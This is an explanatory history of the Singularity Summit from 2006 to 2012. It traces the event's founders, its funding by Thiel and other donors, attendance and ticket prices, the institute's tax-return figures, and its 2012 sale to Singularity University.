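# Who Paid For and Ran the Singularity Summit, 2006–2012

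## The free 2006 summit at Stanford and the support of Thiel and Kurzweil

The Singularity Summit was an annual public conference on artificial intelligence and the future of technology, held from 2006 to 2012. It was named after the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people make the future very hard to foresee. The organization most closely tied to it was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to develop safe AI software and raise awareness of AI's dangers and benefits. It moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in early 2005, a little over a year before the first summit.

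| Year | Dates | City |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May | Stanford, California |
| 2007 | 8–9 September | San Francisco |
| 2008 | 25 October | San Jose |
| 2009 | 3–4 October | New York |
| 2010 | 14–15 August | San Francisco |
| 2011 | 15–16 October | New York |
| 2012 | 13–14 October | San Francisco |

Much of the evidence about the institute's money comes from Form 990, the yearly return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending and officers' pay to the tax authority. Most tax-exempt organizations have to file one, as ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* explains, though smaller ones can use a shorter version, the 990-EZ. The form separates contributions, which are gifts and grants, from program service revenue, which is what a nonprofit earns from its activities. Summit ticket sales therefore counted as program service revenue, while any donations attendees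 made afterward counted as contributions.

The institute filled in these forms itself and sometimes made mistakes. *SIAI* (2011), an independent analysis of the returns by a prospective donor, points out that the 2006 return opens the year with $95,105, while the previous return implies $165,284. The institute had probably left some of its 2005 program costs out of the sum. The same analyst traced all program service revenue up to 2009 to the summit and dated the first of it to 2007, so the institute reported no earnings from the 2006 summit. Any money a co-sponsor gave the institute for the event that year should be among the contributions, where it is hard to tell from other gifts.

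### The event of 13 May 2006

Admission to the first summit was free. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree program on the relationship between people and computers, announced the event jointly with the institute on 13 April 2006. Yudkowsky sent the press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), to a mailing list the same day. The talks were planned for a single Saturday in Stanford Memorial Auditorium. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), would give the keynote. Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and president of the hedge fund Clarium Capital Management, would moderate with Tyler Emerson, then the institute's executive director. The other speakers included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory.

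In a notice on an events website, michaelroyames (2006) put the number of seats at around 1,800. One person commented there that the organizers had just offered seats to the first 200 people on the waiting list to respond. Attendance is less certain, and the evidence only narrows it to somewhere between 1,300 and 1,800. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a blog post saying that more than 1,800 seats were filled and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list. That figure fits the size of the hall, but it came from Kurzweil's publicist, as an attendee noted in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006). Wikipedia's article from 2011 gives 1,300 but cites no source for the number, and editors had already flagged the article for weak sourcing. Both figures could be right if the publicist was counting reservations, since people who reserve free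 seats often don't turn up.

In the press release the Symbolic Systems Program is the host, with six co-sponsors: Clarium, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the design studio MINE, the institute, the Stanford Transhumanist Association and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. The organizers wrote a paragraph about each, but did not disclose what any of them had supplied. Some of it is fairly easy to guess:

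- **Stanford** provided the hall, perhaps for a fee, and the web address at which people reserved seats.
- **The institute** provided staff time. Emerson was one of three press contacts, and the telephone number for general inquiries was his.
- **KurzweilAI.net** came with the keynote speaker, and had a free daily newsletter in which to advertise the event.
- **MINE** probably did design work. A commenter on the events website thought the summit's own site "lovely".
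- **The Stanford Transhumanist Association**, a student group that two freshmen had started in 2004, is more likely to have found volunteers than money.

Clarium and United Therapeutics are the remaining co-sponsors with obvious means to pay for the summit, but there is no figure for either. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $25,000 from Martine Rothblatt, the founder of United Therapeutics, but it gives no dates, and giving to the institute is not the same as paying for the summit.

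The hall was free, but someone still had other bills to pay. The writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine over a life-size 3D video link. An outside firm, Blodgett Communications, dealt with the business press and bloggers. An evening reception at the Computer History Museum was held for speakers, press and "friends of the Institute", which suggests the institute was using the day to court supporters of its own.

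### Who founded the summit

On the conference's page, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute gives the founders as itself, Kurzweil and Thiel. Another common version has Yudkowsky in place of the institute. Emerson described things differently at the time. When a blogger called the institute "the principal driving force behind the event", Emerson replied that this was only "partially accurate". In his words, which the blogger added to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, "this isn't an SIAI event". It was a Stanford event that the Symbolic Systems Program had organized, and the institute was a co-sponsor along with KurzweilAI.net and the Stanford Transhumanist Association. (He left out Clarium, MINE and United Therapeutics, which may have joined later.)

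Emerson was talking about formal responsibility for one event on one campus, and there was no annual series in April 2006. MIRI's version, which dates from after several more summits, is about the series. Emerson probably also had reasons to put Stanford first. The university's name made a subject that many academics thought eccentric more respectable, and a host department would not want an outside group to present the event as its own.

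The evidence suggests that the institute did the work of organizing the summit. Kurzweil's publicist credited Emerson with having "led this effort in conjunction with Kurzweil". Stronger evidence comes from a fundraising drive that the institute completed in February 2006, two months before the announcement. According to Wikipedia, the stated uses of the money included organizing the Stanford summit. A group that was only lending its name would probably not have asked its donors to pay for that. *SIAI* similarly describes the institute as founder "in cooperation with" the other two.

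Kurzweil and Thiel can count as founders in a looser sense, since Kurzweil was the main attraction and Thiel moderated and was the institute's best-known patron. The case for Yudkowsky is weaker. He gave a talk and shared the press release, but none of the accounts from 2006 describes him organizing anything, and his name probably stands in for the institute he co-founded. Emerson, whom Kurzweil's publicist had praised for leading the effort with Kurzweil, appears in neither list of founders.

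### Thiel's gifts

Thiel's only known gift with a documented connection to the summit was his contribution to the February 2006 fundraising drive. According to Wikipedia, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, for a total of $200,000. An earlier drive, in 2004, had raised $35,000 over three months. The money from the 2006 drive went to the summit, more full-time staff and another research fellow, but how much went to each is unknown.

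Clarium's co-sponsorship may have been a further payment or a way to acknowledge the money Thiel had already given. His fund had backed this kind of event before. Accelerating Change, a conference on artificial intelligence and "intelligence amplification", took place at Stanford in September 2005. John Smart, the president of the foundation that ran it, spoke at the summit eight months later. Accelerating Change's *Sponsors Directory* (2005) lists Clarium as the platinum sponsor, one tier below the software company SAP, and KurzweilAI.net among the bronze sponsors. The 2006 press release does not rank sponsors, so it does not show how much Clarium paid, if anything.

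The best-documented gift is from 2007, when Thiel gave the institute $125,000. *SIAI* lists it with $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell, and together the three supplied most of that year's contributions. In May 2007 the institute also announced a $400,000 matching challenge. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described the challenge as "backed by" Thiel and intended to pay for long-term research. Thiel did not give the full $400,000. In its own announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), the institute thanked "our matching fund donors" in the plural and described the purpose more broadly, as research, education and outreach. The $125,000 may well have been Thiel's share of the matching fund.

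Later figures are less exact. Forbes (2009), reporting on that year's summit, said Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000 in all. That must be a low estimate if he paid his 2006 match in full, since his gifts in 2006 and 2007 would then total $225,000. In December 2010 he invited wealthy people to an evening in support of eight unusual nonprofits, including the institute. His foundation promised to match what each guest gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organization. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* gives a rough estimate of 200 guests, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 from the foundation, if every guest had given it the full amount.

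| Year | Thiel's known support for the institute | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Match of up to $100,000 | Staff, a research fellow, the Stanford summit |
| 2007 | $125,000 | None given; possibly part of the matching challenge |
| 2010 | Match of up to $1,000 per guest | General support |

MIRI's current donor lists do not break Thiel's giving down by year. The one dated April 2026 gives a lifetime total of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and places it under past contributors, meaning it has given less than $500 in the last five years. In MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, the foundation is sixth of the twelve donors who have given at least $500,000, directly after the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, whose total is only about $4,000 higher. The foundation's total does not show how much Thiel spent on the summits, because it covers support for the institute as a whole and is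 not limited to gifts made by 2012. It may also leave out what he gave in his own name.

Thiel appeared on stage at four of the seven summits. He moderated in 2006, and in 2007 he opened the summit with Emerson and spoke on financial markets. In 2009 he gave a talk on macroeconomics and sat on two panels, one of them with Yudkowsky, and he spoke again in 2011. He is not on the programs for 2008, 2010 or 2012, although the 2012 summit had a session with several Thiel Fellows, young people whom his foundation pays to pursue projects outside college.

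The only explanation from the time of why Thiel became involved comes from Emerson, who wrote to Fight Aging! in April 2006 that Thiel had been "very impressed by our vision and objectives, and especially by Yudkowsky's work". Emerson had an interest in putting it that way, but he was also turning down credit, because the blogger had seemed to attribute Thiel's support to him alone. Thiel's opinion of Yudkowsky has changed a good deal since. In a September 2025 lecture, according to recordings that Gizmodo described, he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. That remark is about what Yudkowsky stands for now, so it is weak evidence of what Thiel saw in him in 2006.

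### Kurzweil's support

Kurzweil was the only speaker on the program of all seven summits. He gave the keynote in 2006, debated the science writer John Horgan in 2008 and spoke in 2012 on how to create a mind. He joined the institute's board of directors in 2007, and Wikipedia's article still listed him as a director in April 2011. He also co-founded Singularity University, which bought the summit in 2012.

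The arrangement suited both sides. Kurzweil was probably the best-known advocate of the Singularity, and could fill a hall that the institute's own staff could not have filled. For Kurzweil, the first summit came only months after *The Singularity Is Near* was published. The press release includes the book's title and his forecast that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

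These accounts record no gift of money from Kurzweil to the institute or the summit, and no speaking fee paid to him. He is not in MIRI's list of contributors, but the list includes only people who have given $5,000 or more and wish to be recognized, so he could have given less or asked to be left off. KurzweilAI.net, a co-sponsor in 2006, may have paid something, or may have contributed only publicity and its founder's time.

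## The first paid summits, 2007 and 2008, under Tyler Emerson

The institute first sold tickets to the summit in 2007, for $50 each, and charged again in 2008. Tyler Emerson was in charge both times. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he had been executive director since March 2004 and had a background in nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising. A year before his appointment, Yudkowsky had written to supporters that the institute needed an executive director.

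The institute under Emerson moved to Silicon Valley, won Thiel's support and started the summit. Fight Aging! wrote in 2006 that the institute had gone from a personal venture run on force of will to a professional advocacy group since he "took the reins". Emerson may not have been responsible for all of this, and he attributed Thiel's interest largely to Yudkowsky's work.

### Emerson's claim to have created the summit

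In April 2006 Emerson insisted that the first summit was Stanford's event, but he took much more of the credit for the second. He announced it in August 2007 in an email with a press release attached, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007). The release lists him as the summit's chair and quotes him on the need for wider discussion of advanced AI, "which is why I have created the summit".

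The release lists the institute as the only organizer, so by then he had no university department to defer to. He also had some support for the claim from outside the institute, including from Kurzweil's publicist. Foresight Institute's *Reserve now for summit with Drexler Kurzweil Hofstadter Thiel Jurvetson etc moi*, by one of the 2006 speakers, had credited him with putting the first event together. Still, "created" leaves out Thiel's money and Kurzweil's ability to draw a crowd.

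The announcement of the 2008 summit credited more people, naming Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. Later versions of the official list replaced Emerson with the institute or Yudkowsky. Emerson was the press contact for both announcements, so he probably wrote or approved what they said about him.

### The $50 summit of 2007

The 2007 summit ran for two days at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, with 17 speakers announced. A ticket included a reserved seat for both days, two lunches and a Saturday night reception. Emerson wrote that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, and that the institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience and make the subject better known.

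Estimates of the audience range from 600 to 1,000:

- About 1,000, including more than 40 media outlets, according to Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*. Steve Omohundro was a speaker and an adviser to the institute.
- More than 700, according to Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, a San Francisco Chronicle article. This was a forecast, published the day before the summit opened.
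- "600 or so", according to Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report from the event for Reason magazine.

Omohundro may have got his number from the organizers, who knew how many tickets they had sold, while Bailey was probably estimating from the people he could see. Some people who paid $50 for the weekend probably didn't attend both days.

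The institute reported that the summit cost $101,577, according to *SIAI*, Brandon Reinhart's 2011 analysis of the tax returns. The figure is hard to check without the original return, because ProPublica has the filings for 2006 to 2009 only as documents and does not extract their figures.

A nonprofit filing a full Form 990 reports its spending both by program, with a description of what it did, and by type of expense, such as travel, contractors and officers' pay. The summit's $101,577 appears to belong to the breakdown by program, and Reinhart found the money behind it in several sections of the return rather than on a single expense line. A reader who looked only at the line for program expenses would therefore put the cost too low, and one who added the $101,577 to the other expenses would count some of the money twice. It is unclear how much staff time the total includes, which matters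 because the executive director ran the event himself.

Tickets could not have paid for all of this. At $50 each, 1,000 paying visitors, the highest estimate of the audience, would have brought in $50,000, about half the cost. With 600, the total would have been $30,000, less than a third. The higher figure is probably closer, because a commenter on Yudkowsky's blog post announcing the 2008 summit wrote that ticket sales had raised only $50,000 the year before.

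The same commenter said the free summit at Stanford had cost $110,000, all of it from the institute and sponsors, and assumed that the 2007 event had cost more. If the Stanford figure is right, $101,577 seems low for a summit that lasted twice as long and included meals. Perhaps sponsors paid some of the 2007 bills directly, or the institute left some of its costs out of the total. The press release names no sponsors. The Chronicle article calls Thiel "a principal backer" of the event, which could mean he paid toward it or just that he was known to support the institute.

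The summit had six co-sponsors in 2006 and sold tickets in 2007, so *SIAI* is wrong to say that the institute began to accept sponsorships and charge for registration only in 2008. Emerson's press release offered tickets for $50 in August 2007, and Reinhart's own reading of the returns dates the first summit income to that year. The mistake seems to come from the blog post Reinhart cites, in which Yudkowsky warned readers that registration "costs actual money this year". Yudkowsky probably meant that the earlier price, $50 for two days and two lunches, had been close to free.

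### The donors of 2007

The institute could afford to sell tickets below cost because it received large gifts. In 2007, Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell gave $323,000, more than three times the reported cost of the summit. Zahra and Cartmell, who are much less well known than Thiel, together gave $198,000 of this, and Thiel gave $125,000. Cartmell Holdings, presumably Cartmell's company, was also one of the summit's partners in 2008.

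Much of the $323,000 probably came through that year's $400,000 matching challenge. Fight Aging! quotes one of the matching donors, evidently Thiel, who pledged $200,000 and another $50,000 if supporters matched half of the challenge within 45 days. The rest seems to have come through Michael Vassar, a longtime supporter who worked in music licensing. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* credits him with raising a $200,000 challenge grant for the institute that summer. Zahra and Cartmell together gave almost exactly that amount, so they may well have been the donors he found.

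Thiel's $125,000 was well below his pledge, which suggests that supporters did not match the full $400,000. If his half of the matching fund paid out $125,000, supporters would have given about $250,000. One person remembered a similar figure, $270,000, in an online discussion some years later. Another thought the challenge had not reached the halfway mark by its deadline.

None of these gifts is known to have been specifically for the summit. But outreach was one purpose of the challenge, and Emerson gave the summit as an example of the institute's outreach in his press release. So the institute could have used some of the money to cover the gap between ticket sales and costs, and it is hard to see what else would have covered it.

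### The smaller summit of 2008

The third summit was a one-day event on 25 October 2008 at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. Registration was limited to 500, according to *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (2008), the message in which Bruce Klein circulated the announcement. That was half the audience Omohundro had reported for 2007.

Yudkowsky explained in his blog post that past summits had been "media successes" but not fundraising successes, so Emerson and his colleagues were trying something different. He added that the institute would run free events again.

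The institute also changed how it advertised the summit. In 2007 Emerson stressed the low price and the large audience. The 2008 announcement calls the theater "intimate", and Foresight Institute's *Singularity Summit 2008 to explore future of human technological progress* (2008) excerpts summit publicity that promises networking and an exclusive directory of the other participants. This would appeal less to students than to investors and executives, who were the people most likely to become donors.

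The ticket price is unknown, as the announcement only refers readers to a registration page. Cravens (2008), in *The Technological Singularity & Open Manufacturing?*, told a mailing list that students paid half. Another member replied, "what the hell's with the conference registration prices?" That suggests a price well over $50, although the member also described himself as broke.

A rough calculation supports this. *SIAI* says that the cost of the summit rose every year, so the 2008 event presumably cost more than $101,577. To cover that from 500 tickets, the institute would have needed to average more than $200 a ticket, and it was giving discounts.

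It may not have needed to charge that much, because donors had apparently offered to match ticket sales. The commenter who gave the 2007 ticket income wrote that Thiel and Cartmell would add two dollars for every dollar spent on tickets. Another commenter, apparently an organizer, confirmed the rate and said that Thiel was among the matching donors but Cartmell was not "at this time". On those terms the institute would receive three times the price of each ticket, so an average price of about $68 would have covered the previous year's cost. The institute would probably have reported the matching money as contributions on its tax return, so the summit income reported for 2008 may be much less than the event brought in.

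### Sponsors and organizers in 2008

The announcement lists 15 "partners" but not what any of them gave. Four had been co-sponsors in 2006: Clarium, KurzweilAI.net, MINE and United Therapeutics. The rest were Cartmell Holdings, the venture capital firm DFJ, the X PRIZE Foundation, the Long Now Foundation, the Foresight Nanotech Institute, IEEE Spectrum, Robotics Trends, Twine, Powerset, Novamente and SciVestor.

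Some of them gave at least publicity. Foresight, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, wrote about the summit on its blog. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, advertised a 15% discount for its members in *Singularity Summit 02008* (2008). IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, could publicize the summit to its readers. Clarium, Cartmell Holdings, DFJ and United Therapeutics are the most likely to have paid in cash, but that is a guess based on their lines of business.

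The list of speakers also included people from several partners, such as the executive editor of IEEE Spectrum, the chair of the X PRIZE Foundation, and the creator of Twine, a web application. A speaking slot may have been part of what a partner got in return, or the speakers may have brought in their organizations. Thiel is also on the list, but not on the final program.

Klein's message could give the impression that he was only passing on news. He sent it from an address at Novamente, an AI company whose founder, Ben Goertzel, was also the institute's director of research. The only contact in the announcement is Emerson, listed as "Curator". Other people forwarded the same text, including Fox (2008), whose *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* asked readers to promote the event on their blogs.

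But Klein did help run the 2008 summit. Two days after it, Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher who had spoken there, thanked "Tyler Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein, Jonas Lamis, Gyale Young, and other volunteers" for organizing and running it (Modha 2008, *Singularity Summit 2008*). He had no obvious reason to flatter any of them. In February 2009, he again named the first four, as the most notable organizers (Modha 2009, *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*). Klein was therefore part of a small team under Emerson, most of whom seem to have been unpaid. There is no similar list for 2007, and the press release names only Emerson as an organizer.

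The 2008 summit's financial result is unclear. *SIAI* dates the summit's first surplus to 2010, so the 2008 summit at best broke even, not counting any matching gifts. The institute as a whole spent more than it took in that year, for the only time between 2002 and 2009. Reinhart thought it was using up its surplus from 2007, when gifts were unusually large.

The deficit is weak evidence that the summit lost money, because the institute was also spending more on other things. It raised Yudkowsky's base salary by 20%, started a summer intern program and made a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source AI project that Goertzel directed. The institute's filing for 2008 also gives less detail than the full return for 2007, because it used the shorter 990-EZ.

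### Emerson's departure

Emerson left the institute in early 2009, a few months after the San Jose summit. The news came on 16 February, when Vassar introduced himself as the institute's president in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009) and wrote that he had been taking over its management "over the last few weeks". He said that volunteers, donors and researchers should now contact him instead of Emerson, but he did not explain why Emerson had left or thank him for his five years in the job. The disappointing fundraising and the deficit may have contributed to the departure, but no one involved is known to have said so. Vassar intended to keep the summit, which he called one of the institute's successes.

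## The summits of 2009 to 2012 and their share of the institute's budget

Vassar's first summit as president, held in New York in October 2009, was also the first outside California. He had been building a community in the city since 2006 or 2007, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), and it became the institute's largest outside the Bay Area. He may have chosen New York because this community gave him volunteers and an audience.

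### Vassar, Willey and Muehlhauser

Three people had senior roles at the institute during these four summits:

- **Michael Vassar** was president from February 2009 until late 2011. He introduced the 2009 summit, gave a talk in 2010 and debated the economist Tyler Cowen in 2011.
- **Amy Willey**, later Amy Willey Labenz, organized the summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012. She became chief operating officer in April 2010.
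- **Luke Muehlhauser** became executive director in November 2011, a month after that year's summit. Only the 2012 event took place under him, and he gave a talk at it.

Willey joined as an intern in September 2009, a few weeks before the New York summit. That November she discovered that someone was embezzling money from the institute, and it hired her as chief compliance officer the next month, partly because of this discovery. Timelines gives these details, citing Willey herself, and lists her as executive producer of the summits.

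In the January 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser credited Vassar with building the summit into a "valuable cultural asset" and named Willey as the other person "chiefly responsible" for its quality. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanks the same two people. Farewell letters tend to be generous, but Muehlhauser was in charge in 2012 and could have claimed some of the credit himself, so his account is probably fair. He did not say who did Willey's job in 2009, when she had only just arrived.

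Muehlhauser also wrote that Vassar had nearly doubled the institute's budget between 2009 and 2011. The institute's income rose by only about half in that time, from $631,794 to $946,356. He may have meant spending, which reached $955,744 in 2011.

### The New York summit of 2009

A weekend ticket for the New York summit cost $498, almost ten times the 2007 price. Just over 800 people attended. One attendee's slides put the event's cost at $120,000 and its revenue at $180,000, which would mean a surplus of $60,000. These are round numbers from someone outside the institute, and their source is unclear.

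The revenue figure in the slides is close to the official one. According to a reader of the institute's 2009 tax return, its conference income was $194,686, about 8% more than the slides show. Late payments or rounding could explain the difference.

Either figure is far below the roughly $398,000 that 800 full-price tickets would have brought in. An income of $194,686 equals about 390 tickets at $498, or an average of $243 per attendee. The attendees included speakers, journalists and volunteers, who probably paid nothing, and others may have had discounts like those the institute offered in 2008. If part of the income came from sponsors, attendees paid less than $243 on average.

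The cost figure is harder to check. It is 18% higher than the cost the institute reported for 2007, which is plausible for an event of similar length in a more expensive city. But it probably leaves out the pay of the institute's staff, which an attendee could not easily have estimated.

The surplus in the slides also conflicts with Reinhart's analysis, which dates the first surplus to 2010. The two figures may include different costs. The institute lost $118,803 in 2009 to theft by two former employees, about twice the surplus in the slides.

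### The summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012

The 2010 summit was in San Francisco, apparently at a hotel. Reinhart wrote that it was "purported to be the largest conference so far". A commenter on *SIAI* said attendees were served food and coffee at Boudin, a nearby bakery café, because the hotel's catering cost more.

The institute's program service revenue for 2010 was $158,891, 18% less than the conference income for 2009. If the audience really was larger, the average income per attendee must have been much lower. With 1,000 attendees, it would be $159. Perhaps the institute lowered its prices or gave away more places. It may also have recorded some sponsors' payments as contributions, which would make the summit's income look smaller than it was.

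The summit returned to New York in 2011. Two months earlier, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put the usual attendance at about 1,000. MIRI's later page on the summit gives "over 800", which is a safer general figure because it fits the 2009 count. Program service revenue rose to $282,134, although some of this may have come from other activities.

The last summit the institute ran on its own was at the Nob Hill Masonic Auditorium in San Francisco, according to MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Muehlhauser called it "our most professional Summit yet". Program service revenue in 2012 was $295,086, the highest of the four years from 2009 to 2012.

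The tax figures give a rough idea of what people paid, although they do not include ticket prices. With an audience of 800 to 1,000, the summit's average income per attendee would be $282 to $353 in 2011 and $295 to $369 in 2012. If the full price was still around $498, many people must have paid less or nothing.

Sponsors are harder to trace in these years than in 2008, when the institute announced 15 partners. Reinhart mentions income from sponsorships, but the August 2011 plan lists "gain corporate sponsors" as a goal for the summit, which suggests that companies were not yet paying much. Neither the plan nor the two newsletters in which Muehlhauser looked back on the summit names a sponsor for 2010, 2011 or 2012.

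The plan listed the summit as one of the institute's four top priorities for 2011–2012. The institute was considering summits abroad, for example in Australia, if it could run them profitably, and it expected the existing summit to keep growing without extra funds.

### Summit income in the tax returns

Program service revenue made up between 17% and 31% of the institute's income in these years.

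| Year | Program service revenue | Contributions | Total revenue | Program services as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $194,686 | $432,139 | $631,794 | 30.8% |
| 2010 | $158,891 | $756,002 | $914,898 | 17.4% |
| 2011 | $282,134 | $664,211 | $946,356 | 29.8% |
| 2012 | $295,086 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | 18.1% |

The figures for 2010 to 2012 are from ProPublica's summary of the returns. The summary has no figures for 2009, so that row is less certain. The first two amounts in the row come from the reader of the return mentioned above. The 2009 total comes from Willey, who emailed it to the charity evaluator GiveWell after an interview that Karnofsky (2011) wrote up. She called it "gross receipts", which can differ slightly from total revenue.

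Over the four years, program services brought in about $931,000, or 23% of all income. The share varied mainly because other income did. In 2010, contributions grew by 75% while summit income fell. In 2012, total income included $332,324 from the sale of assets, and without that the year's share would have been 22.7%.

The figures for 2011 and 2012 may also include fees from rationality courses. According to the strategic plan, the institute ran a Rationality Minicamp and a Rationality Boot Camp in 2011. Reinhart stated that all program service revenue came from the summit, but the latest return he had was for 2009. If the 2011 summit earned as much as the previous New York summit, about $87,000 of that year's program service revenue would have come from other sources. Camp fees could explain some of this amount, but the 2011 summit could also have earned more than the earlier one.

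Later returns do not help separate summit income from training income. Program service revenue fell to $1,203 in 2013, but by then the institute had sold the summit, and its rationality training had moved to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. The summit probably brought in most of the money in 2011 and 2012, since it was much the larger event, but the amounts in the table are best read as upper limits on its income.

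These figures are also gross receipts, from which the institute had to pay for the venue, travel, food and other costs. A summit that took in $282,134 could still have lost money. In 2011, when program services provided almost 30% of income, the institute as a whole ran a deficit of $9,388. Its total spending had risen by $311,000 from the year before, and some of that increase may have gone to the summit.

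ProPublica's summary gives total expenses and some categories, such as executive pay, but no costs for individual programs. The full returns, linked from MIRI's finances page, include those costs, but as with the 2007 figure, it may be unclear how much staff time they cover. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI began tracking the costs of all its major projects only in 2012, which is also the first year for which it lists a review by an independent accountant.

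### Reinhart's case that the summit paid for itself

Reinhart based his analysis on the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009, copying the figures into a spreadsheet. He also took his estimates of summit attendance from the returns. For more recent events, he relied partly on conversations with people at the institute.

He had expected the summit to lose money but found that its income had kept pace with its rising costs, and that in 2010 it "generated surplus revenue". He did not yet have the return for 2010, and his first draft, from April 2011, had described the summit as roughly breaking even. The claim of a surplus therefore probably came from the institute and not from his own reading of the accounts. In December 2011 he added a note that an update with the 2010 data was on its way, but the published analysis still lacks it.

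Some evidence suggests that the summit made a surplus. In February 2011, staff told GiveWell that it was "(slightly) revenue-positive". Willey, who had organized the 2010 event, was one of two people who commented on the notes and corrected them, and she left the phrase unchanged. The strategic plan also describes the summit as "beginning to yield a profit". But all three statements seem to come from the institute, so they are not independent.

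The 2010 return limits how large the surplus could have been. Reinhart believed the summit's cost rose every year. If so, and if it cost $120,000 in 2009, as in the attendee's slides, it cost at least that much in 2010, and the surplus was at most about $39,000. This fits the word "slightly", but it fits less well with Reinhart's remark that the summit was "showing better results on the revenue chart each year", because income had just fallen.

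Reinhart cited the surplus as evidence that the summit was not using donations that could have funded research. A conference that covers its costs takes nothing from other programs, Reinhart argued, so any good it does is "effectively free". If it persuades even one person to donate or to work on the dangers of AI, the institute is better off.

This is correct only if the costs include the time of the institute's own staff. In early 2011 Willey earned about $50,000 a year and Vassar about $60,000. If the 2010 summit took up half of Willey's year and two months of Vassar's, their pay for that time would be $35,000, almost the whole of the largest likely surplus. If the institute didn't count their time, the summit roughly broke even at best, and they could have spent those months on something else.

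Other staff worked on the summit too. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January 2013, and MIRI gave the sale of the summit as one of the reasons. Willey also left partly because of the sale. Both were senior employees, and their departures suggest that the summit had taken up a good deal of their time.

The summit also tied up cash because the institute had to pay for a venue before most of the ticket money came in. The strategic plan mentions "recurring cash-flow pinches" from renting event spaces and meeting the payroll. At the start of 2010, the institute had net assets of about $170,000, not much more than the cost of a summit. If tickets had sold badly, it would have had to cover the loss from donations, so its donors bore a risk even in years when the summit made money.

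Any gifts that the summit prompted would count in its favor. In 2010 the institute received almost five times as much in contributions as in program service revenue. If the summit prompted just 5% of that year's gifts, it raised about $38,000, as much as the largest likely surplus. It could then have lost a little money on tickets and still have been worth running.

It is hard to show that the summits prompted gifts. The largest donor, Thiel, gave $250,000 in the year or so before the GiveWell interview, but he had supported the institute since before the first summit. Jaan Tallinn co-funded a $125,000 matching challenge that began in December 2010, and he first appears on a summit program the following year, though he may have been in the audience earlier. The institute also found donors in other ways. When MIRI asked people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across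 it, four named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

Contributions rose by 32% in 2013, the year after the last summit, to $1.33 million. This is only weak evidence against the summits having had a large effect on contributions, because people who had discovered the institute at a summit could go on giving for years.

Reinhart also valued the summit for making the institute's ideas respectable, but the results were mixed. The strategic plan lists three speakers who went on to do work relevant to the institute's mission: the philosopher David Chalmers, the economist James Miller and Steve Omohundro. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, told the institute's staff that many distinguished people were loosely connected to it through the summit, but that few of them explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

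## The sale of the summit to Singularity University in December 2012

The institute sold the summit to Singularity University less than eight weeks after the October 2012 event in San Francisco. Singularity University ran short courses on fast-developing technologies for executives and graduates at a campus in NASA Research Park in Silicon Valley. It had taken students since 2009. Kurzweil had co-founded it and was its chancellor.

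### The terms

Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. It acquired the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the domain singularity.org, then the institute's web address. The institute received an undisclosed sum and agreed to change its name and to remain a co-producer of the summit "in some succeeding years".

The announcement did not specify which years, or how the two organizations would divide the work and the income. The joint production does not appear to have happened, as the October 2012 summit was the last. MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes outreach on a much smaller scale: a new website, a few talks at universities and technology companies, and two events for the institute's own community in the Bay Area. The institute's tax return for 2014 lists a short book and a launch party for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as outreach, but no summit.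 The institute earned only $1,203 from its programs in 2013, though this is weaker evidence, because Singularity University could have kept all the ticket money from a joint event.

The first paragraph of the press release credits the institute with founding the summit, but the last credits only Kurzweil and Thiel. The second version suited the buyer, Singularity University, because Kurzweil was its chancellor.

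### The new name

Muehlhauser said in the press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute began its work on self-improving AI. Singularity University used the word for rapid technological change in general, and people often confused the two organizations. Someone from the institute wrote online that they had explained the sale to a contact, who then replied as if the institute had been the buyer.

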